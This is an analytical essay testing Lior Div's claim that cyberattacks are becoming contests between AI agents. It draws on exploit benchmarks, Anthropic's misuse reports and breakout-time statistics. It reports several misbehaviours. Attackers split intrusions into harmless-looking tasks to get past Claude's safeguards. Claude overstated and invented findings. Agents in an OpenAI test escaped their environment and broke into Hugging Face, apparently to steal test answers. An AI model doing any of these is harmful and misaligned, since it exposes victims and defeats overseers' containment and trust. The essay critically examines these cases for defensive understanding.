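# Lior Div's claim that cyber conflict is becoming AI against AI

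## What Lior Div claims and where he speaks from

Lior Div is a security entrepreneur who argues that cyber conflict, the struggle between computer intruders and the organisations they break into, is becoming a contest of AI against AI. He mainly means AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. He says that attackers will use these agents, that defenders working at human speed will then fall behind, and that defenders can keep up only by using agents of their own. He has argued this since 2024 in interviews, podcasts and articles, lately with the slogan "fight fire with fire".

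Div grew up in Israel and became an officer in Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, which he compares to the American National Security Agency. He said on a 2026 podcast, VentureFizz's *Episode 429*, that he planned and carried out hacking operations there and later did the same kind of work for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In 2012 he co-founded Cybereason, which makes software that detects intruders on business computers. Fortune (2019) credited the company with exposing a spying campaign inside at least ten mobile carriers. CTech's *Cybereason founders' 7AI raises record $130 million Series A in breakneck rise* reported that investors valued Cybereason at about $3 billion in July 2021 and about $300 million a year later. In April 2023 Cybereason (2023) announced a new chief executive and said that Div would become an adviser. He and his co-founder Yonatan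 Striem-Amit left that year and set up 7AI in Boston. CTech's *Cybereason co-founders unveil new AI startup, raise $36 million in Seed funding* reported the new company's seed round in June 2024. 7AI raised $130 million in a Series A round, the next stage of investment, in December 2025.

Div's company, 7AI, sells the remedy he recommends, AI agents that investigate security alerts. Every organisation that accepts his argument is a possible customer, so his figures need checking, though he may still be right.

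### From alert to investigation

Div wants to hand agents work done by the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. Its members may be employees or a hired service, and they work around the clock. Security software sends them automatic warnings, called alerts, about events such as a login from an unusual country or an attachment that resembles known malware. Div described the routine in an interview with the video outlet theCUBE at the New York Stock Exchange, published in February 2026. An analyst decides whether each alert points to a real attack (alert triage), and the team responds if it does. He estimates that one alert takes half an hour on a good day and sometimes hours. The number of people on shift limits how many alerts the team can handle.

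Software already does part of the job. In *How agentic AI handles the speed and volume of modern threats*, an October 2024 interview with Help Net Security, Div explained what agents would add. Conventional automation follows "if-then" rules, and the programmer who writes them must foresee every case. When an email arrives with text, a link and an attachment, for example, rules can send all three for inspection. If the attachment proves malicious, the rules cover only the next steps the programmer foresaw, and an analyst has to find out whether anyone opened the file and what it did next. Div said an agent can continue without a script, for instance by starting an investigation in the software that records activity on individual computers. He compared conventional automation to teaching a self-driving car with if-then rules, which might work in a controlled setting but would fail on a busy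 street.

An agent can also use what the organisation already knows. Div's example is an alert about an internet address that an internal database lists as part of routine network scans. The agent finds the entry and dismisses the alert, while an analyst with a long queue may not remember it. Most SOCs get more alerts than they can handle, so they examine only those ranked most urgent. Div argued that agents could examine them all. This would matter whenever a real intrusion first shows up as a low-ranked alert.

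When the interviewer asked for a real case, Div said that agents investigated faster than people "by orders of magnitude", but did not name a customer or an incident. 7AI launched publicly four months after the interview.

### The argument

Div's statements of the past two years add up to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes attacks cheaper.
2. Attackers will use AI agents, and attacks will speed up.
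3. Teams working at human speed cannot keep up.
4. Only defensive agents can.

Therefore cyber conflict becomes a contest of agents against agents.

Div states the first premise most fully in *The Cyber AI Parity Window* (2026), where his main example is phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. He says research and writing that once took skilled people weeks now take five minutes. The second premise depends on his view of the attackers. Div told theCUBE that they are well-funded organisations, some criminal and some working for governments, and that such groups will adopt a new technology before anyone else.

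Div gives numbers for the third premise in *What Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Actually Means for Defenders* (2026). On average, an analyst reads an alert 56 minutes after it fires and then investigates it for 70 minutes, and more than half of the alerts are false alarms. At 70 minutes per investigation, ten analysts on an eight-hour shift can finish about 68. If a team already at that limit receives twice as many alerts, half of them go unexamined. An organisation with enough money could hire more analysts.

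Hiring does less to reduce delay. Div cites an average breakout time of 29 minutes, which is how long an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another system in the network. A 70-minute investigation is too slow to stop that move, even if an analyst starts as soon as the alert fires. Cheaper attacks mostly worsen the shortage of analysts, while faster attacks worsen the delay. Div often treats the two as one problem, but evidence of the shortage would come from counts of attacks, and evidence of the delay from timings of intrusions.

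In the April 2026 article on Mythos, Div called machine-speed defence "the only logical response" to machine-speed attack. He uses "machine speed" for work paced by software and "human speed" for work paced by people. Speed alone does not establish his fourth premise, because fixed automation already runs in fractions of a second. His case for agents in particular depends on a point he made in October 2024, that rules fail when an attacker does something the person who wrote them did not foresee.

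### The factory

Div compares the attacking side to a factory. He asked theCUBE's viewers to think of a whole operation instead of a single break-in. The operation's members identify a target, prepare the tools, break in and choose the next target. People used to do all of this, but now, he said, one agent can pick the target, another can prepare tools to suit it and a third can run the steps of the intrusion. He calls such a group of agents a swarm.

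The picture connects the first two premises. In a group staffed by people, each additional victim takes more hours of skilled work, so the group has to choose victims worth the effort. If agents do the work at every station, one more attempt takes little extra effort, and nobody has to be awake to start it. Div called the attackers' resulting ability to turn new tools on their victims "endless". That is an exaggeration, because a factory of this kind would still need computing power and a way in, and Div himself said in the same interview that attackers most want a legitimate user's credentials.

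His wording leaves it unclear how much of the factory exists. In the interview, he said that an attacker "can" now have these agents and that the swarm was only starting to attack. He was firmer in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), his written summary of the conversation, where he wrote that attackers are "already building factories of agents". In May 2026, he used a conditional again in CRN's *How 7AI Is Rebuilding The SOC Around Agentic AI*. "If the bad guys are going to have access" to this technology, he said, everything the industry did in the past 30 years will change.

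Div probably uses the conditional out of habit rather than to back away from the claim. On the VentureFizz podcast, he used almost the same sentence to describe the idea he and Striem-Amit formed after ChatGPT's release, and added that they had no proof of it at the time. By 2026 he considered it confirmed.

### From volume to a deadline

The claim has changed since 7AI first appeared. One early version, a LinkedIn post from June 2024, may not be Div's. According to the post, attackers were "harnessing the power of AI" for unprecedented assaults, and defenders needed the same technology. CTech attributes the words to Striem-Amit, while ISRAEL21c's *Unleashing the power of AI to stop cyber attacks* attributes them to both founders.

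In an October 2024 interview with Help Net Security, Div worried most about volume. He said attackers could generate more phishing emails and malware variants than any team of analysts could handle. In his account, attackers use AI to produce text and code but only defenders have agents, so the conflict is already AI against AI but not yet agents against agents. He raised volume again in December 2025, in the announcement of 7AI's Series A round (7AI, 2025). He said security teams kept adding people and detection tools to handle growing numbers of alerts, and "the math just doesn't work".

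Div began describing AI agents on the attacking side in February 2026, first in the factory interview at the start of the month and then in *The Cyber AI Parity Window* on the 26th. In the article he stressed speed as well as volume, and used the term "parity window" for a limited period in which defenders have the same AI as attackers. He saw the clearest signal of the future in an espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had reported the campaign in November 2025.

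Two months later, in April, Div wrote that security chiefs had stopped asking whether AI worked for security and were now asking "How much time do we have?" His answer was less than they think, and less than last year. Anthropic had by then announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and write working code that exploits them, and had restricted access to it. Div saw Mythos as a signal of what models without safeguards would soon do, not as the threat itself, since Anthropic controlled it. He repeated an estimate from Anthropic's Logan Graham that comparable models could be widely available in six to twelve months.

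In *Can specialized security survive Daybreak and Mythos?*, a podcast released on 21 May by the security news outlet CyberScoop, the hosts pressed Div on whether defensive agents close the gap with attackers or merely keep pace. The slogan about fire fits either outcome, and Div and his company have promised both. In his February summary of the stock exchange interview, Div wrote of giving defenders the upper hand. In May CRN reported 7AI's belief that its platform could put defenders on an even footing with attackers. An even footing would leave the two sides roughly where they were before AI, but with both paying for agents.

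Div's most recent statement dates from August 2026. 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window* has no byline, but the writer refers to the February article as his own, so the words are Div's. He was responding to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, were only months behind the best models. Div called the parity window the opportunity and wrote that "the defender's window is the deadline". He dated the start of the wider spread to a model release due at the end of that month. He also admitted that he had expected large companies to need years to trust agents to investigate alone, when they had needed only months. That forecast was about how fast customers would adopt his product, so the error is not evidence about how fast attacks are changing.

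Div's warnings are urgent, but his account of the past has varied. In April he wrote that defenders had long had time on their side, and in August that time had favoured attackers for thirty years. Both can be true, because he was measuring different things. The April remark concerns the delay between the existence of a flaw and its use in attacks, which gave defenders a chance to repair it. The August remark fits the history he gave in February, in which states kept new hacking tools to themselves for years. The same AI could hurt defenders by shortening the delay before flaws are exploited and help them by giving them new tools at the same time as attackers.

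### What he concedes

Div wrote in February 2026 that "AI hasn't invented new attack categories." Intruders still deceive employees, steal passwords and exploit flaws, and in his view AI changes how much these methods cost, how fast they work and how many people can use them. This is hard to reconcile with his remark on VentureFizz that thirty years of the industry's work would become almost irrelevant. If the methods are the same, older defences fail where they are too slow or too few, but repairing a flaw still prevents attackers from exploiting it, however fast they are.

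Div also insists that people stay in charge and that nobody in security will lose a job to agents. This is more cautious than Pandagle's *Inside the Innovation-First Mindset*, which summarises an interview with Striem-Amit as describing systems that handle threats from start to finish "without human intervention". Div's own answers vary. When theCUBE's interviewer asked whether AI would run the SOC outright, he said yes. He may only have been going along with the question, since he later told her that security operations do need people.

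His definition of "in charge" has loosened over time. In October 2024 he told Help Net Security that analysts could review and approve an agent's actions beforehand, which puts a person in the loop at each step. By February 2026 he wanted people on the loop, supervising the agents and stepping in when needed. In 7AI's August article he described customers who, once they trust the agents' investigations, switch on automatic remediation (the repair or blocking of an attack) for cases where the evidence is unambiguous. He had explained why on VentureFizz, where he said that a person in the loop keeps the machine from working at machine speed. By that reasoning, the faster attacks become, the less often a person can approve a response before it happens.

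## Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

Div's main evidence that AI makes attacks cheaper is a study of phishing emails. In February Div wrote that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-generated phishing emails, compared with 12% for "human-written" ones, and that the AI campaigns cost 95% less. The study shows a large saving in labour, but emails by human experts also got 54%, so it does not show that AI is more persuasive than people.

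### The phishing study

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the link in a phishing email.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
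|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | One email written to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI | A separate email for each person, based on an automatic web search | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same, with corrections where needed | 56% |

Div's 12% is the rate for the control email, which was spam that the researchers had toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it. That control was easy to beat because personalised phishing generally works better than untargeted phishing, whoever writes it, a pattern that *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) notes in earlier research.

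The tie between AI and experts is a rough result, because with groups this small the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The experts also had an easier task, since a single invitation to join a research project suited a group of students and academics. Heiding and colleagues doubted that one email would work as well on a larger, more varied audience.

The evidence on cost is better. Researching and writing an email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target for four targets, far less than the weeks Div describes. When AI did the research and writing and a person checked the result, the time fell by 92%, to under three minutes. Without the human check, each email cost about four cents in computing.

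A model in the same paper estimates the profit, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136. At a click rate of 54%, an email then earns about $1.70 on average, whether an expert or the AI wrote it. An expert can produce two emails an hour, while someone using the AI tool can send 60. If the phisher's time is worth $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, the expert loses about $2 an hour and the AI user makes about $95.

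Those profit estimates are probably too high, because the researchers took the 2.35% from legitimate marketing and left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also estimated that the labour to build such a tool would cost about $16,000, which a phisher would recover only after about 10,000 targets.

The experiment used models that are now two years old. Newer ones may write better emails, but writing each one already costs only four cents, so there is little left to save. Whether the emails get through could matter more. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it flagged 97% of them and none of 18 legitimate ones. If mail providers could filter that well, only about one phishing email in 36 would arrive. In the paper's model, sending 36 costs about $1.80, slightly more than the one that arrives would earn. Better filtering could therefore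 cancel the saving, though 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would spare real mail.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Div's factory also needs agents that can break into systems. In his April article on Mythos, Div cited a test in which Anthropic's models tried to write working exploits for the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did. The test did not measure break-ins at real organisations. Div does not give the number of attempts, so his article doesn't show the success rate, but the contrast with the earlier model is still striking.

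Broader evidence also points to a jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, combines about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

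Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos had made flaws much easier to find. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos and up to $100 million in credits, so some of the rise may be due to money spent on searching. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out the flaws that mattered. Both advantages save skilled labour for attackers as well as defenders.

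### What a break-in costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Taking over its simulated corporate network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

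The model started with access to a network that had no defenders or defensive tools, and it faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once inside, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, used this test to argue that AI attacks were expensive. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, he estimated the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, depending on the mix of text read and written. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. He wrote that a criminal could easily hire several human operators for that amount.

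Hutchins's estimate is probably much too high. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Opus 4.6. Even his lowest figure would make Mythos Preview 29 times as expensive as Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge far less for repeated text than for new text.

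If a Mythos run instead cost ten times as much as an Opus run, or $850, each success would cost about $2,800 at three successes in ten runs. That is also the price of 20 hours of an expert's time at $140 an hour. On that assumption, attacking a network nobody was defending cost roughly as much with AI in April as with a hired expert.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview captured the same network in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the price per attempt was unchanged, that halves the cost of each success. The new version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already become the second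 model to complete one of the institute's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute also tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its estimate the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since exceeded the projections. Any price from an April test is therefore probably out of date.

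### When attackers get these models

Access to Mythos Preview is restricted, so its level of skill will lower costs for most attackers only when they can get a similar model. Div quoted a forecast by Anthropic's Logan Graham that this would happen in six to twelve months, which means between October 2026 and April 2027. Open-weight models are the best test of the forecast, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

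The AI Security Institute's July comparison found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on security tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only November's Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6.

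Both comparisons were with models older than Mythos, and the UK institute cautioned that the results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos had made. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did not repeat it. It beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but remained far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

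Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. The company announced it on 14 August but held back the downloadable version for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared it to Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) because both could build complete exploits on their own. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the UK institute had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

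By that comparison, attackers had a model of the Mythos kind in under five months, sooner than Graham expected. Benchmark scores suggest that it was weaker:

- eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported a score of 54.4% on one exploit-writing benchmark, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the June successor that Epoch AI considered only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In a six-hour test on another, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.
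- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from August gives the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.
- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, its best result so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

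In a blog headline on 2 October, 7AI put the lag at four months. That fits the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but it is shorter than the lag on Barry's index. The forecast itself has held up well. An unrestricted model with the same kind of ability arrived early, and an equally strong one could still arrive within Graham's range.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. The UK institute estimated $46 for a 100-million-token run with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The saving disappears on harder tasks if the cheaper model gets stuck, as GLM-5.2 did partway through the simulated network.

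### The rest of the bill

On 20 October, 7AI published a blog post headlined "AI Agents Breached 100+ Companies at $50 Each". The $50 figure is believable as a computing bill, since it is close to the price of one long run with GLM-5.2. The full cost of a break-in would also include the operators' time, servers, any stolen passwords they bought and failed attempts. The figure comes with no breakdown, so it doesn't show that whole attacks have become this cheap.

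Many criminals also have cheaper options than employing a skilled team, such as renting malware and phishing tools or buying access to a company's network. MalwareTech argues that nearly all of these services cost less than building and maintaining an AI system. To save these criminals money directly, AI has to cost less than the services they can already buy. It may still save them money indirectly if sellers use it to provide those services for less.

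In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze (2026) of the security firm TrustedSec accepts that Mythos reduces the work of writing exploits, but argues that most intrusions still begin with phishing, stolen passwords or known flaws that nobody has patched. A criminal who can buy a working password gains nothing from an exploit that is easier to write. Elze expects the saved labour to matter more when a patch has been published but users have not yet installed it, because attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong.

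*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an October experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced a working exploit without human help for about $1,000 of computing, and the researchers compromised six recent versions of the browser. An attacker could use the same exploit on many people until the update reached them, so the cost per victim could be far below $1,000.

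## Whether attackers use AI agents and whether attacks are faster because of them

Div's second premise is that attackers use AI agents and that attacks are faster as a result. There is good evidence that attackers use agents, although nobody knows how common this is. The evidence that agents make attacks faster is much weaker, because the best-known measurements of attack speed come mostly from intrusions run by people.

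### The GTG-1002 campaign

The espionage campaign that Div called the clearest signal of the future came to light in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

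The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and told it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, then passed them to several copies of Claude. These agents mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. They mostly used ordinary open-source tools.

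Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. People chose the targets, and the operation stopped for their approval before the main steps, such as starting a break-in, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. In a shorter announcement of the case, the company estimated perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

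During the attack, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have little to check the account against because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the volume and timing of requests to Claude. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the British security company Sophos, treats the campaign as the publicly known attack that came closest to being autonomous, but calls it "anomalous" and not a sign of a trend.

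### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Five of the cases illustrate the range.

| Attackers | Scale | Part of the work done by agents |
|---|---|---|
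| GTG-20006, a suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Checking whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilding it until they did not |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | About 200 customers of one breached software company | Nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in 34 hours |
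| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | About 50 organisations targeted | Searching network equipment for flaws, with more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Searching for and testing weaknesses in parallel |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Exploring targets, reviewing code and checking findings |

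GTG-10007 comes closest to the factory that Div described in February, and had built something very like it by August 2026. A lead agent divided the work among many others, with separate lines of work to look for flaws, develop malware and explore foreign government networks. Some of this continued while the operators were away. Two of them were undergraduates.

These cases are easier to check than GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical traces for several of them, and Microsoft had already described the Russian group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users in July. Microsoft's description supports the account of that operation, though not necessarily the account of how much of it the AI carried out.

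Anthropic adds that these are its most notable cases and "aren't typical misuse". People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The attackers all did their hacking with models weaker than the Mythos class.

Simpler uses of AI appear to be more common. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use, in 67.3% of the accounts, was to create attack tools such as malware. A person can do that with a chatbot and then carry out the attack by hand.

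Sophos found one case without an AI company's records. In May 2026 its analysts discovered an unauthorised machine on a customer's network where about 12 AI agents were writing malware and testing it against security products, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways to avoid detection. Sophos estimates that this took days instead of weeks. The evidence did not fully support the almost complete success recorded in the agents' notes, but the operator later stole data and deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

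The operator in that case saved time in preparation. Sophos found no sign that the finished malware contained AI, and the number of days spent writing it does not show how quickly the operator moved once inside a victim's network. Faster preparation still hurts defenders, because attackers may soon replace a version of the malware that security products have been updated to recognise.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

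The most fully documented intrusion by AI agents came from an OpenAI test rather than from criminals. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its own models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion driven "end to end" by AI, which Hugging Face detected and analysed largely with AI of its own.

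7AI saw the attack on Hugging Face as proof that people can no longer keep up. Its article *The Era of Autonomous Hacking Is Here*, which has no byline, describes a hypothetical attacker who takes 17,000 actions while an analyst works through a morning's queue of alerts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took far longer than a morning. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that they took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is about 163 actions an hour over 107.8 hours, or about 650 in a four-hour morning.

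The pace also varied, from about 47 actions an hour on the slowest full day (1,135 in total) to about 320 an hour on the busiest (7,677), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A person could not keep up 163 actions an hour for days, so 7AI is right that the volume was unusual. But Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and a count of attempts does not measure how fast the agents made progress.

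The whole campaign took four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Breakout time covers only the first move from one system to another, so neither period is comparable to it. The time from the first foothold to full control of the servers is a closer match. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives that time as 4 hours and 53 minutes, about ten times the 29-minute average that Div cites.

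Full control is harder to gain than access to a second system, so the agents may have reached a second system sooner. Skilled people have also been fast. In one intrusion in 2025, members of the criminal group Scattered Spider phoned a help desk, got a password reset and copied the network's main store of account credentials within three hours of getting in. Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases include an AI-assisted attack that went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about the same amount of time. The networks were different, so these times cannot show which kind of attacker is faster, but they don't suggest that agents have become much faster than people.

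Sophos draws a different lesson from the incident than 7AI does. Ross McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Nobody set out to attack Hugging Face, the techniques were familiar, and existing detection caught the intrusion because the agents made so much noise. He also considers it the best real example yet of an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Both judgements seem right. The attack happened because OpenAI failed to contain its agents. It shows that agents can get into a real company's systems without anyone directing them, but not how many criminals have agents this capable.

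### What CrowdStrike's figures measure

Div's figure of 29 minutes is the 2025 average in the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company that sells AI-based defence. The average covers intrusions by criminals, not governments, and has fallen every year since 2021.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
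| 2022 | 84 minutes | 14% shorter |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 26% shorter |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 23% shorter |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | 40% shorter |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change, from 48 minutes to 29, as a 65% increase in speed. This is correct, because intruders are working about 1.65 times as fast, but it is easy to misread as a 65% drop in time. The time fell by 40%, whereas a 65% drop would have brought it to about 17 minutes.

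In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) linked the fall in breakout times to AI. Marcus Hutchins disputed this on MalwareTech in September 2026, pointing out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The table shows only one fall that clearly came before that, from 98 to 84 minutes. His argument is stronger against agents than against AI in general, because the average breakout time had already halved by 2024, before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The full CrowdStrike report also finds no evidence that attackers had adopted agents at scale by the end of 2025.

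Other kinds of AI may have saved attackers some time. CrowdStrike names a ransomware group, Punk Spider, that used AI-written scripts to collect passwords and destroy evidence. Intruders were also increasingly using stolen logins and the victim's own software, and 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025 involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. An intruder with a valid login may need no special tools to reach the next system. AI may account for some of the 40% fall in 2025, but the data do not separate its effect from that of the change in methods.

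The fastest recorded times don't establish whether AI agents are speeding up attacks either. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds, but the company does not attribute it to an AI agent. In another case, a group called Chatty Spider began trying to copy data out of a law firm within four minutes. The group had persuaded an employee to grant access to a workstation, and then used an ordinary file-transfer program and Google Drive. CrowdStrike detected the activity before the group finished copying the data.

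Why attacks got faster doesn't affect Div's third premise, because a slow investigation fails against a fast person as well as a fast program. The cause matters more for his forecast. If people achieved most of the speedup without agents, the past trend does not show that agents will make attacks faster still, though they could.

CrowdStrike's other headline figure is that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. The company doesn't formally define the term. Its closest description is attackers that "have integrated AI into their operations", which could include a group that used AI only to translate its messages into Ukrainian, one of CrowdStrike's examples.

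The count also appears to include every attack by a group that uses AI, even attacks made without it. CrowdStrike's chart of AI-related incidents covers four groups, including Punk Spider, and shows a 134% rise for one of the four. Elsewhere, CrowdStrike gives the same 134% as the increase in all of Punk Spider's intrusions, which reached 198 in 2025. If that is how the count works, the 89% means that groups that use AI carried out more attacks. The figure would be better evidence about AI if CrowdStrike also showed that attacks by groups that don't use AI had grown more slowly.

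A newer figure has a similar problem. In August CrowdStrike (2026) announced that detection leads triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. These leads are signs of possible intrusion that its analysts follow up. But a customer's own agent might trigger one too, and the announcement does not give the share that came from attackers. It also does not give a newer average breakout time.

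### Mandiant's 22 seconds and minus seven days

In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and a second group takes over, often to deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

The main reason is better coordination between criminals. The first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost at once and the first doesn't need to find a buyer after the break-in. The 22 seconds therefore measures the hand-off between groups, not how fast anyone moves through a network. It also applies only to attacks with a hand-off, which made up 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers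 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Mandiant also reported a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, which Analytics Drift explains as attackers using flaws before patches exist. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 24 days before its patch and another ten days after, the mean is minus seven. The figure shows that patching often comes too late to prevent the first attacks, but not how long attackers took to find the flaws or whether AI helped them. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* adds that most breaches still begin with common security gaps.

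### Worms, scripts and the number of criminals using agents

Hutchins's second objection is that attacks have run at machine speed for decades. His best example is SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm (a program that spreads by copying itself). The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Language models are slow by comparison, because they produce their output piece by piece.

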